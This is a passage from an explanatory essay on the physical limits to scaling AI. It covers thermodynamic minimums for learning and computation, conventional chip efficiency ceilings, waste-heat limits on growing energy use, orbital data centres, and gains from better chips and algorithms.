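with both quantities in bits. Suppose that the signal is either 0 or 1, that the system's state nearly always matches it, and that the signal flips at one step in ten. The system then holds about 1 bit about the present value, which provides 0.53 bits about the next one. The other 0.47 bits do not help with prediction, and the system loses 0.47 × kT ln 2 at every step. If the signal were completely random, the loss would be a full kT ln 2.

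The system loses more energy as it settles after each change, so the formula gives only a minimum for the total loss. In *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, Quenneville and Sivak (2018) tested simple models and found that non-predictive information accounts for all the lost energy only when the signal changes very slowly.

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, studied something closer to a neural network. Their model is a single neuron that has to learn whether or not to fire in response to each of a set of input patterns. Thermal noise jostles the neuron's weights, a spring-like force pulls them towards zero, and a learning force pushes them towards the right answers. Goldt and Seifert proved that

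information learnt ≤ entropy gained by the weights + heat released ÷ temperature

with everything in the same units. The ratio of the left side to the right is the efficiency of learning, which can never exceed 1. With a single weight, a stronger push stores the answer more reliably but releases heat in proportion to the square of its strength. Applying the push gradually reduces the heat, so the most efficient learner pushes hard and slowly. In a large network that followed a simple biological rule, strengthening the connections between cells that fire together, the efficiency stayed below 1 even without any heat, partly because the rule doesn't use all the information in the examples. *Theoretical bound of the efficiency of learning* (2022) derives a stricter limit of the same general kind and applies it to quantum dots and networks of living cells.

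Takahashi and Hayashi extend the Goldt–Seifert result to what a learner knows about the structure of its environment, rather than the particular data it saw. A learner learns about the structure only through the data, so it cannot know more about the structure than it has absorbed from the data, and the same minimum heat per bit applies. In a closed cycle at room temperature, a learner can gain at most 1 ÷ (kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰, bits per joule. They caution that the exact inequality depends on how the learner is modeled, and they treat the limit as a benchmark that current hardware is far from reaching.

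They also calculate a figure for real language models, using two sizes of Pythia. Moving from 410 million to 1 billion parameters saves 0.45 bits per token on a standard test, or 450 million bits over a billion tokens, and takes an extra 4.4 billion joules of training. That is about 0.1 bits per joule. The figure depends on the number of tokens, which is an arbitrary choice. Over a trillion tokens, it would be about 100 bits per joule for the same two models. It therefore doesn't show that Pythia's training was 10²¹ times worse than physics allows.

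### Fitting a straight line

D'Ambrosia and colleagues apply Landauer's principle to one of the smallest learning problems there is: finding the slope of a line through zero that best fits n data points. The computer reads in the points, calculates the slope, saves it and clears everything else. Its minimum heat is

kT ln 2 × (n × information per point − information in the slope)

A million points with two 16-bit numbers each contain at most 32 million bits, and the slope contains at most 16. The minimum energy is then about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, nearly all of it for clearing the data. The minimum is lower for less noisy data, because one number in each pair then better predicts the other. The formula is almost the same if the computer approaches the slope in small steps, as in training a language model, because each step erases the old slope and saves a new one, and these terms cancel from one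 step to the next.

D'Ambrosia and colleagues then add demand for the model, which they assume grows with its accuracy. Extra data is sometimes not worth the energy, because noise in the data limits how accurate any prediction can be.

The same reasoning gives the minimum heat released by erasing a language model's training text. Fifteen trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry at most 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, and erasing that many bits would release at least 7 × 10⁻⁷ joules. But the formula compares only the input with the output, and leaves out everything the computer writes and erases in between.

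### Whether memorisation is especially wasteful

Still and colleagues found that a system wastes energy when it holds information that does not help prediction. Their formula describes a system whose state the signal keeps changing. A trained model's parameters usually stay fixed while it answers questions, so the formula doesn't apply to the facts stored in them. The result therefore doesn't show that a model full of memorised text is wasteful, which would have supported premise 2.

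The formula also includes only information about the next value of the signal, so a birthday that someone will ask about tomorrow counts as useless today. Memorised details can be predictive, too. Feldman's theory, described earlier, shows why the best learner may have to memorise rare examples.

Goldt and Seifert's bound does not single out memorisation either. The correct answers in their model are random, so the neuron has no rule to learn and can only memorise them. Goldt and Seifert studied rule learning in a second paper, *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (2017).

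Under the linear regression formula, the minimum heat falls as the output retains more of the input, so a computer that memorised every data point would have no minimum. Summarising the data in one slope must release some heat because it discards the rest of the information. Memorising only postpones the heat, since a full memory must eventually be cleared before it can be reused.

Takahashi and Hayashi's measure penalises memorising noise by definition, because it counts only bits of structure as learning. Memorisation could still waste energy in practice if developers build larger models than they otherwise need so that the models can hold facts. The waste would come from the extra arithmetic and data movement, which use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum.

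### The minimum cost of a trillion parameters

Suppose a model has 10¹² parameters and stores 3.6 bits in each, the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured in small models. It then holds 3.6 × 10¹² bits. Writing them over old contents has a minimum cost of

3.6 × 10¹² × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 10⁻⁸ joules

which is enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by a millimetre. A large training run uses about 10¹⁵ joules, going by the earlier estimate for Grok 4. That is 10²³ times as much, so the minimum for storing knowledge has no practical bearing on how far developers can scale. Even if the capacity estimate were a thousand times too low, the ratio would still be 10²⁰.

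The energy used in training goes into the operations that find the right parameter values. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for each bit the model can store. At 2 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, that is about 280 joules per bit. Using the stored knowledge takes further operations, because the model must run again for every token it writes.

Those operations have their own Landauer minimum if the chip erases information as it works. Suppose each one erases 1,000 bits, a rough allowance for a 16-bit multiplication. The whole run would then release at least 1.4 × 10⁹ joules, or 400 kilowatt-hours, about what an average American home uses in two weeks. The actual run used around 700,000 times as much.

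### Why the published gaps differ so much

Published estimates of how far hardware is from the Landauer limit range from a factor of 10³ to 10²⁰. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates the gap at 10³ to 10⁶ for one switching event in a chip, and 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ for one token of a language model's output. *Optimal Space-Time Tradeoffs for LCP-Based Similarity Retrieval* (Byriukov, 2026), a paper about database search, mentions a gap of about 10¹⁰ without deriving it.

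The estimates differ because they count different things. In the table below, the energy figures for a logic gate and Nvidia's H100 chip come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The figure for El Capitan, an American government supercomputer, comes from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026).

| What the energy pays for | Energy in joules | Bits in the comparison | Energy ÷ Landauer minimum |
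|---|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 3 × 10⁴ to 3 × 10⁷ |
| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| One 64-bit operation on El Capitan | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Generating one token | 1.8 | 12 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training, per bit stored (example above) | 280 | 1 | 10²³ |

The range for a gate is higher than that of Litowitz and colleagues, but the two overlap. Byriukov's 10¹⁰ is close to the figure for a whole 64-bit operation, which may be what he meant. Sharma warns that such comparisons are rough because one arithmetic operation involves many bit operations.

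The figure for a token reflects both the hardware's inefficiency and the number of operations the model performs, though Litowitz and colleagues describe it as a measure of the hardware. They divide 1.8 joules, a mid-range estimate for one token, by the minimum energy needed to erase the 12 bits that they take a token to represent. They also estimate that generating a token takes about 10¹² operations. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the hardware uses about 600,000 times the minimum energy for those operations. The remaining factor of roughly 10¹⁴ arises because the model performs so many operations to produce 12 bits. A perfect irreversible chip running the same model could not remove that factor. Removing it would require a model that needs fewer operations, and nobody knows how few would be enough.

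### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Ho and colleagues list typical figures for energy use inside a modern processor, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and warn that the figures vary by chip and task.

| Action | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from external memory | 5 |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1 to 10 |

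Reading a single 16-bit number from external memory takes 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the arithmetic done with it.

A wire has to fill with electric charge before it can carry a signal. This takes ½CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the wire holds at a given voltage. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, so charging one to 0.7 volts takes about half a picojoule per centimetre of length.

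Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but making wires thinner does little to reduce their capacitance per centimetre, which has stayed near 2 picofarads since at least 2007, according to industry reports that Ho and colleagues checked. Thinner wires also have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation could reduce the capacitance by a factor of four at most, and the best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Spacing the wires further apart would make the chip larger, and signals already have little time to cross it. At the H100's clock speed, even light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle. Chips have also gained more wiring, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it. In 2004, wires accounted for about half of the energy that one team measured in switching activity, and Ho and colleagues think wires probably account for most of it now.

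A language model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters has to read 1.6 trillion bits to produce one token for one user. At 5 picojoules per bit, that takes 8 joules, while the arithmetic takes only 0.03. Providers therefore serve many users at once, so that each parameter they read contributes to many answers. With 100 users, the energy for reading falls to 0.08 joules per token, which is still more than the arithmetic takes.

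Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, because moving a bit does not erase it. Conventional chips use energy to move bits because they charge wires and then throw the charge away.

### The ceiling for conventional chips

Nearly all processors use a design called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), in which transistors switch by charging and discharging. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient such chips could ever become by adding the energy needed to switch the transistors and the energy needed to charge the wires between them.

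A transistor that stored its bit with only kT ln 2 of energy would keep flipping at random because of thermal noise. Reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, and Ho and colleagues assume between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They estimate that one operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. The lower figure is for a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which has about 300 transistors and switches perhaps a tenth of them each time. The upper figure allows for the control circuits that real chips also need.

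For the wires, they assume that engineers might cut the capacitance per centimetre by up to a factor of ten, bring transistors much closer together and run the chip at between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Voltage matters most because energy use depends on its square, so going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut the energy by a factor of 49. In theory, a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but it would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

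In the middle of these ranges, both energies are about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues sampled randomly from the ranges many times and found a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction.

That ceiling is for 4-bit numbers, which are much less precise than the 16-bit numbers developers have commonly used for training. The size of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should use 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling for 16-bit numbers is therefore 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times for the possible improvement. Comparing the 4-bit ceiling with the H100's 16-bit figure would overstate the room for improvement, putting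 it at more than 3,000 times.

Sharma puts the peak efficiency of Nvidia's newest platform, Rubin, at about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, which leaves a similar room for improvement, a factor of about 190. This peak overstates the chip's efficiency because it is for "sparse" calculations, where the total includes many multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Sharma assumes only 10¹² FLOP per joule for real workloads on current systems.

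The estimate is a first attempt, as its authors say, and its inputs are mostly informed guesses. It also excludes chips that compute reversibly, use analogue signals or light, or do arithmetic inside the memory. Premise 3 therefore holds for conventional chips, with an estimated ceiling on energy efficiency about two hundred times the current level. For computing in general, physics sets a minimum energy only for erasing information.

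The largest training run that Epoch AI considers likely to be possible by 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If chips became 200 times more efficient and reached the 16-bit ceiling, they would need about 7 × 10¹⁴ joules for that run, which is less than training Grok 4 took, for 400 times the computation. However, chips will not reach that ceiling by 2030.

Ho and colleagues also calculate that the ceiling would allow about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year if a single training run used as much energy as the whole world consumed in 2021, including fuel for transport and heating. That is ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. If training runs reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and kept growing fourfold a year, they would pass 10³⁵ FLOP within ten years.

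The ceiling also limits how cheap computation can become. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If hardware prices kept falling and electricity prices did not, the price of computation would eventually depend mainly on the cost of electricity.

### What causes today's diminishing returns

Takahashi and Hayashi attribute today's diminishing returns to how learning algorithms converge and to engineering losses such as idle hardware, memory traffic and cooling, not to thermodynamic limits.

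Of these causes, the behaviour of the algorithms explains most of the decline. The improvement from one more joule falls as C^(−(α+1)), where C is the computation already used and α is the scaling exponent. If α is one sixth, ten times the computation makes each additional joule about 15 times less useful. Unless engineering losses grow with scale, reducing them makes every joule achieve more, as a more efficient chip would, but doesn't change the factor of 15.

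## What endless growth in energy use would do to the planet

A more efficient chip does more work with each joule, but every joule it uses still ends up as heat. If energy use grew forever, that heat would eventually make Earth uninhabitable, even if all the power came from clean fusion. Some papers published in 2026 argue that AI has brought this limit within a human lifetime, or even within a few years. They reach this conclusion by assuming that all the world's energy use grows at AI's rate, or by attributing warming caused by greenhouse gases to human waste heat.

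### Which energy adds heat

Other uses of energy end in heat, as computing does. A car's motion becomes heat in its brakes, its tyres and the air, and lamplight warms the walls that absorb it. Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A planet with an extra source of heat therefore warms until it radiates the extra heat away.

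Using coal, gas, uranium or fusion fuel adds new heat, because their energy would otherwise stay stored. Sunlight that the ground absorbs turns into heat anyway, and a solar panel just lets a data centre use some of that energy first. Wind and water power also use energy that would have become heat anyway.

Solar power adds some heat to the planet because panels are often darker than the ground they cover. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) derives the effect. If the ground reflects 30% of sunlight, a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel adds 0.3 joules of heat for every joule it supplies. Real panels convert only about a fifth of the light, which raises the figure to 1.5 joules, though a panel over dark ground adds almost none. A nuclear plant adds about three joules, since it turns only a third of its heat into electricity.

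The heat from all human energy use now averages 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

### A constant divided by the growth rate

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith calculate when growing energy use would reach various physical limits. Nachtrieb is at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Smith is at Blue Origin, a rocket company that plans to put data centres in orbit.

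If energy use grows at a steady rate r, then after t years it is e^(rt) times its starting value. It reaches a given limit when

t = k/r, where k = ln(limit ÷ current use)

The calculation starts from energy use of 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), an average of about 20 terawatts. For fuel, it compares the total stock with all the energy used up to that time, which makes k depend slightly on the growth rate. The main fuel is deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in seawater that fusion reactors might one day use.

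| Limit | k | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 9.1 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | 10.0 | 333 | 67 |
| The oceans run out of deuterium | 20.4 to 22.0 | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's entire output | 30.6 | 1,020 | 204 |
| New stars are needed faster than light can reach them | 40.3 to 35.5 | 1,343 | 237 |

Because k is a logarithm, large errors in the limits hardly matter. If the oceans held ten times as much deuterium, k would rise by 2.3, delaying the end by 77 years at 3% growth and 15 years at 15%.

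The boiling date needs a small correction. The equations start Earth at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), the temperature sunlight would maintain without a greenhouse effect, but the actual surface averages about 288 kelvin. Starting there lowers k to 9.3 and shortens the time to boiling from 333 years to 310.

### Whose energy grows at 15%

The growth rate is a much larger problem. The 15% is the recent growth rate of data centres, which used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith attribute all of this growth to AI, although AI accounts for only part of it. They then calculate the headline dates by applying the 15% to all 633 exajoules, including petrol for cars and gas for heating. Data centres used about 1.5 exajoules in 2024, a quarter of one percent of that total.

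If data centres grew at 15% a year and everything else at 3%, data centres would take about 50 years to match the rest of the world's energy use. Earth's surface would reach boiling point after 107 years instead of 67.

Even the slower rate, 3% a year, is higher than the 2.1% average annual growth in the world's total energy use since 1964. It is closer to the recent growth in electricity use alone.

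The paper's computer simulation models energy demand from AI, growing at 15%, separately from all other demand, growing at 2%. Fusion keeps up with demand until the deuterium runs out in about 2200. But the simulation has no heat limit, and by the paper's own calculation the oceans would have boiled around 2131, with about 70 years of fuel left.

There is also no reason to expect 15% growth to last a century. The IEA's projection for data centres implies a similar rate until 2030, but no further. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow the growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text for training.

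### One degree instead of boiling

Warming would seriously harm people long before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam cite work suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 °C could cause global biodiversity to collapse. At a surface temperature of around 57 °C, a planet may begin to lose its water to space.

A more useful threshold is 1 °C of warming from waste heat alone, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. For small changes, their formula is

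warming ÷ surface temperature ≈ extra heat ÷ (sunlight × share absorbed)

Warming the Earth's surface by 1 °C would take 3.3 watts of extra heat per square metre, about 80 times today's waste heat from human energy use. This assumes a surface temperature of 288 kelvin and sunlight of 1,360 watts per square metre, of which the Earth absorbs 70%.

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists' central estimate, which includes feedbacks, is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C. That is 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree. If waste heat triggers the same feedbacks, warming the surface by 1 °C would take roughly 30 times today's energy use (1.3 ÷ 0.04), and the constant k would be about 3.5.

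| What grows | Years to 1 °C of direct warming | Years to boiling |
|---|---|---|
| All energy use, at 3% | 116 | 333 |
| All energy use, at 15% | 23 | 67 |
| Data centres at 15%, everything else at 3% | 62 | 107 |

These dates assume that all the energy comes from sources that add heat, so a world running largely on solar power would have longer. They mark when energy use becomes high enough to cause 1 °C of warming. The warming itself would come later, because the oceans heat up slowly.

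Waste heat is therefore a limit, about a century away at ordinary growth rates. The last row is the relevant one for AI. To reach the limit, data centres' energy use would have to keep growing 15% a year for six decades. By then, they would use about 25 times as much energy as the whole world does now.

### The 6.5-year countdown

Two other papers suggest the danger could come much sooner. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades will be Earth's limited capacity to absorb heat, ahead of data or money. They sketch four possible futures, which differ in how society uses the energy that AI saves elsewhere, for example by finding better routes for ships. In one of them, energy use rises past a limit and the ecosystem collapses. They give no figure for the limit, so their curves are illustrative and don't predict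 when a collapse would happen.

The sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), does give a date. Zhu and Zhu take the world to be 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming and estimate that each further degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules. Earth currently gains about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, because it absorbs more energy from the Sun than it radiates. The countdown is then

(0.3 × 4.76 × 10²³) ÷ (2.19 × 10²²) ≈ 6.5 years

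The division is correct, but AI's heat barely affects the result. Earth is gaining energy at a rate of about 690 terawatts. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of that rate. If every data centre stopped releasing heat today, the countdown would lengthen by about four and a half hours. All human energy use equals only 3% of Earth's energy gain.

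Most of the imbalance is solar energy that greenhouse gases keep from escaping, but Zhu and Zhu describe it as "un-emitted waste heat", and their equation treats it as the sum of human waste heat from various sources. Elsewhere they acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause and that AI's heat is currently minor.

They also describe a runaway future in which heat from computing shortens the countdown to four or five years. That would require AI to release an average of 200 to 430 terawatts of heat from now on, 10 to 20 times humanity's entire energy use.

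The world may well pass 1.5 °C of warming within a few years, but greenhouse gases would be the cause. That figure is also a political goal, and the paper doesn't show that the global ecosystem would collapse on reaching it. Data centres contribute to climate change when they run on gas or coal. Cleaner electricity would fix that, but it would barely change the direct heat from the chips.

### A ceiling on computation

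*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, caps the world's computation at about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, a limit based on waste heat.

The cap is the product of two estimates. The first is the efficiency ceiling for conventional chips, about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers. The second is the energy available for computing, which Epoch AI sets at 1% of the heat Earth radiates. That is about 5 × 10²² joules a year, roughly 80 times the world's present energy use.

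That much new heat, spread over Earth's surface, comes to about 3 watts per square metre. It would warm the planet by nearly 1 °C without feedbacks and by more than 2 °C with them. The cap therefore rests on a judgement about how much warming people might accept, and more computation would be physically possible on a hotter planet. The cap would also be 16 times lower for 16-bit numbers.

The estimate could be as low as 8.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP a year, assuming less efficient chips and no more energy than the world uses now, or as high as 5 × 10⁴¹, assuming more efficient chips that release as much heat as the whole planet does today. Doubling the heat Earth emits would raise its surface temperature by more than 50 °C even without climate feedbacks, and people would not survive that.

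*GATE* assumes that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Grok 4 used about ten times as much. The central cap is 400 billion times larger than Grok 4's training run, but if training runs grew fourfold a year, a single run would reach it in about 19 years. It would reach the low end of the range in about 14 years and the high end in about 25.

Fourfold annual growth therefore cannot last beyond the middle of the century, however generous the assumptions. A shortage of money or electricity would probably stop it before heat did.

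### Moving the computers into orbit

One proposed solution is to put the computers in space, where they can use sunlight that would otherwise miss Earth and radiate most of their heat away from it. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites*. SpaceX calls the network Starmind and plans its first launch for late 2027. The licence requires all the satellites to be in orbit by November 2040. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, which draws on trade-press reports of the licence, puts the average computing load at 175 kilowatts per satellite. A million of them would use 175 gigawatts, about three times the average power of all data centres in 2025.

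The hardware in orbit today is tiny by comparison. The start-up Starcloud launched one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and trained a small model on it. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a test satellite with four of its own AI chips, together about as powerful as one server. The chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to shut down and cool off, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*

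### Cooling in a vacuum

A satellite can cool its chips only by radiating heat, because a vacuum carries none away. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) uses the same fourth-power law that governs Earth's temperature. At 370 kelvin (97 °C), each square metre of radiating surface sheds about 1,060 watts, so a megawatt of computing needs about 940 square metres, counting both sides of the panel. This assumes a perfectly radiating surface and ignores the heat that the radiator absorbs from its surroundings.

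Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, allows 2,500 square metres of radiator per megawatt. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, reports a figure equal to about 1,200. A gigawatt would therefore need about 1.2 to 2.5 square kilometres. Turyshev's design needs more than twice as much area for solar panels as for radiators, so cooling makes a satellite larger and more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

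Engineers are trying to make the structures lighter. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a two-by-three-metre water-cooled radiator that weighs about 5 kilograms and sheds 2 kilowatts of heat. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the back of the solar array, so that the same panels collect sunlight and radiate heat.

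### The price of a launch

Whether data centres in orbit can compete with those on the ground depends heavily on their mass. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, assumes that a tonne of satellite can support 100 kilowatts of computing. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Van Berkel puts the launch cost at $2 billion, assuming that SpaceX's Starship rocket brings the price down to $200 per kilogram. A one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build, so the launch would be a small part of the total cost.

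Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates that the satellites would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms, launching a gigawatt would cost $8 billion at Starship's target price, but about $136 billion at the current list price of SpaceX's Falcon 9. He calculates that building and launching the satellites would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total to match the cost on the ground. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. To match it, Starship would have to meet its price target and the satellites would have to be cheap to build.

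SpaceX would also need far more launches. Musk is aiming for 30 Starship flights a day by 2030, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). The company's record is 165 orbital flights in a year.

Satellites are better suited to answering users' questions than to training models. One satellite might handle a request by itself, whereas the thousands of machines in a training run must constantly exchange updates. Van Berkel estimates that today's laser links between satellites would provide about a thousandth of the network capacity of a data centre on the ground, and that training in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much. He calls this a rough indication, and much faster links are in development.

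Satellites also affect the atmosphere when they burn up at the end of their lives, typically after about five years. In a simulation by US government scientists, 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entering each year left enough aluminium oxide particles to change temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5 °C. If a million two-tonne satellites were replaced every five years, 400,000 tonnes would re-enter each year.

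### Why orbit only postpones the limit

Putting the computers in orbit would keep most, but not all, of their heat off the planet. From 550 kilometres up, Earth fills about 30% of the full sphere of view, so a satellite that radiated heat evenly in all directions would send about 30% of it toward Earth. Engineers could reduce this by turning the radiators edge-on to the ground.

If energy use keeps growing exponentially, a much larger energy supply delays the limit by surprisingly little. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, going from using all the sunlight that strikes Earth to using the Sun's entire output would take 717 years at 3% annual growth, but only 143 years at 15%.

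Drawing energy from other stars would not remove the limit either. If energy use grows at a rate r, the volume of space that supplies it has to grow at the same rate, and its radius at a third of that rate. At 15% growth a year, the edge of a region 20 light years in radius would have to move outwards at the speed of light. At 3%, it would reach that speed at a radius of 100 light years. Beyond that size, the energy supply could grow only as fast as the volume of a sphere expanding at light speed, and steady exponential growth would have to end.

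## How far better chips and algorithms can offset the cost

Energy use cannot grow exponentially forever, but language models could keep improving on a fixed supply of energy if developers got enough extra work out of each joule. Each generation of chips performs more operations per joule, and better algorithms and training data let a model reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers measure computation and these software gains together as effective compute. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles the effective compute of a training run.

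### Progress on a fixed supply of energy

Suppose that a developer uses the same amount of energy for its largest training run every year, while effective compute per joule grows by a factor of g a year. After t years, a loss that follows a power law with exponent α falls to g^(−αt) of its starting value. It halves after

t = 1 ÷ (α log₂ g) years

where log₂ g is the number of times that effective compute per joule doubles in a year.

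In a simple version of this calculation, Coveney and Succi assume that chips double in performance every year, a rate they call Huang's law, and that α is 0.1. A twofold improvement then takes ten years. Huang's law is about speed, so the result holds at constant energy only if the faster chips draw no more power.

Real chips have improved more slowly than that. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI clusters' 16-bit performance per watt grew 1.34-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 1.43. (Their separate trends, 2.5-fold a year for performance and twofold for power, imply 1.25, the bottom of that range.) But Coveney and Succi's calculation leaves out algorithms, which by a widely cited estimate improve about threefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a g of about 4, so effective compute per joule doubles twice a year and the ten years become five.

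The answer also depends on the exponent. The corrected Chinchilla law gives 0.178 for the reducible loss, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured only 0.093 in models with up to 29 million parameters, after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9. It cites another study that found 0.092 to 0.106. At 0.093, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the computation instead of 49 times. The larger number is close to the critics' figure for the total loss. The studies used different text and split it into tokens differently, and nobody has shown which exponent better describes today's largest models.

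| Loss and exponent | Years to halve, chips alone | Chips, and algorithms at 3 times a year | Chips, and algorithms at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, 0.05 | 47 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Total loss, 0.1 | 24 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Reducible loss, 0.093 | 25 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Reducible loss, 0.178 | 13 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The rows for the reducible loss are more consistent with the threefold estimate, because that estimate comes from a formula with an irreducible loss. If the rates in the middle column held for ten years, effective compute would grow about a millionfold with no increase in energy, and the reducible loss would fall by 73% to 92%.

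Developers are also speeding up progress by using more energy. Training computation has grown about 4.2-fold a year and algorithms have improved threefold a year, so effective compute has grown nearly 13-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.178, the reducible loss therefore halves about every 1.5 years, compared with 2.8 years at constant energy. On these figures, a developer that froze its energy use would progress at a little over half its current pace, whatever the exponent. That result depends mostly on the threefold estimate for algorithms, which is much less certain than the trend in chips.

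### More operations per joule

Pilz and colleagues attribute nearly all of the efficiency gain in AI clusters to new chips. Efficiency jumped each time Nvidia released a new generation, while savings in cooling and power conversion added less than 5% a year, since data centres already waste little energy in either.

If chip efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, conventional chips will reach their ceiling, about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, in 18 years. With a scaling exponent of 0.178, that entire improvement would cut the reducible loss only by a factor of about 2.6. Chips alone therefore cannot offset the power law for long, and most of the offset must come from software.

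Pilz and colleagues compare all the chips at 16 bits, so the energy savings from lower precision come on top of the trend they found. Moving a 4-bit number takes a quarter as much energy as moving a 16-bit number, and multiplying it takes roughly a sixteenth as much. At 4 bits, reading 100 billion parameters from external memory would take 2 joules instead of 8.

Rounding a model's parameters to fewer bits can reduce how much knowledge each one stores. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter at 8-bit precision but only 0.7 at 4-bit. A 4-bit model would therefore need nearly three times as many parameters to store the same facts, and it would take up about 40% more memory than the 8-bit version. 4-bit precision may be enough for other abilities.

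Software can also save energy by moving less data. When a language model processes a token, it compares that token with the ones before it, a step called attention. Flash Attention makes these comparisons in small blocks that fit in the chip's own memory, so the chip never writes the full table of results to external memory and reads it back. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Estimates of algorithmic progress that count only operations therefore miss this saving.

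### Fewer operations per answer

A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Coveney and Succi repeat speculation that GPT-4.5 had 5 to 10 trillion parameters but used only about 600 billion at a time, or 6% to 12% of the total.

Mixture of experts saves less energy than those percentages suggest, because a model that uses a tenth of its parameters is weaker than one of the same size that uses them all. Gundlach and colleagues adopt earlier studies' estimate that the technique halves the training computation needed to reach a given performance.

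In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters and 100 simultaneous users, each token takes 0.08 joules for reading parameters and 0.03 for arithmetic. If the model uses only a tenth of its parameters per token, the arithmetic falls to 0.003 joules. But the reading still takes about 0.08 joules per token, because the 100 users' tokens need different experts and the chips have to read nearly all the parameters. To reduce the reading energy per token as well, the provider has to serve more users at once, a practice called batching.

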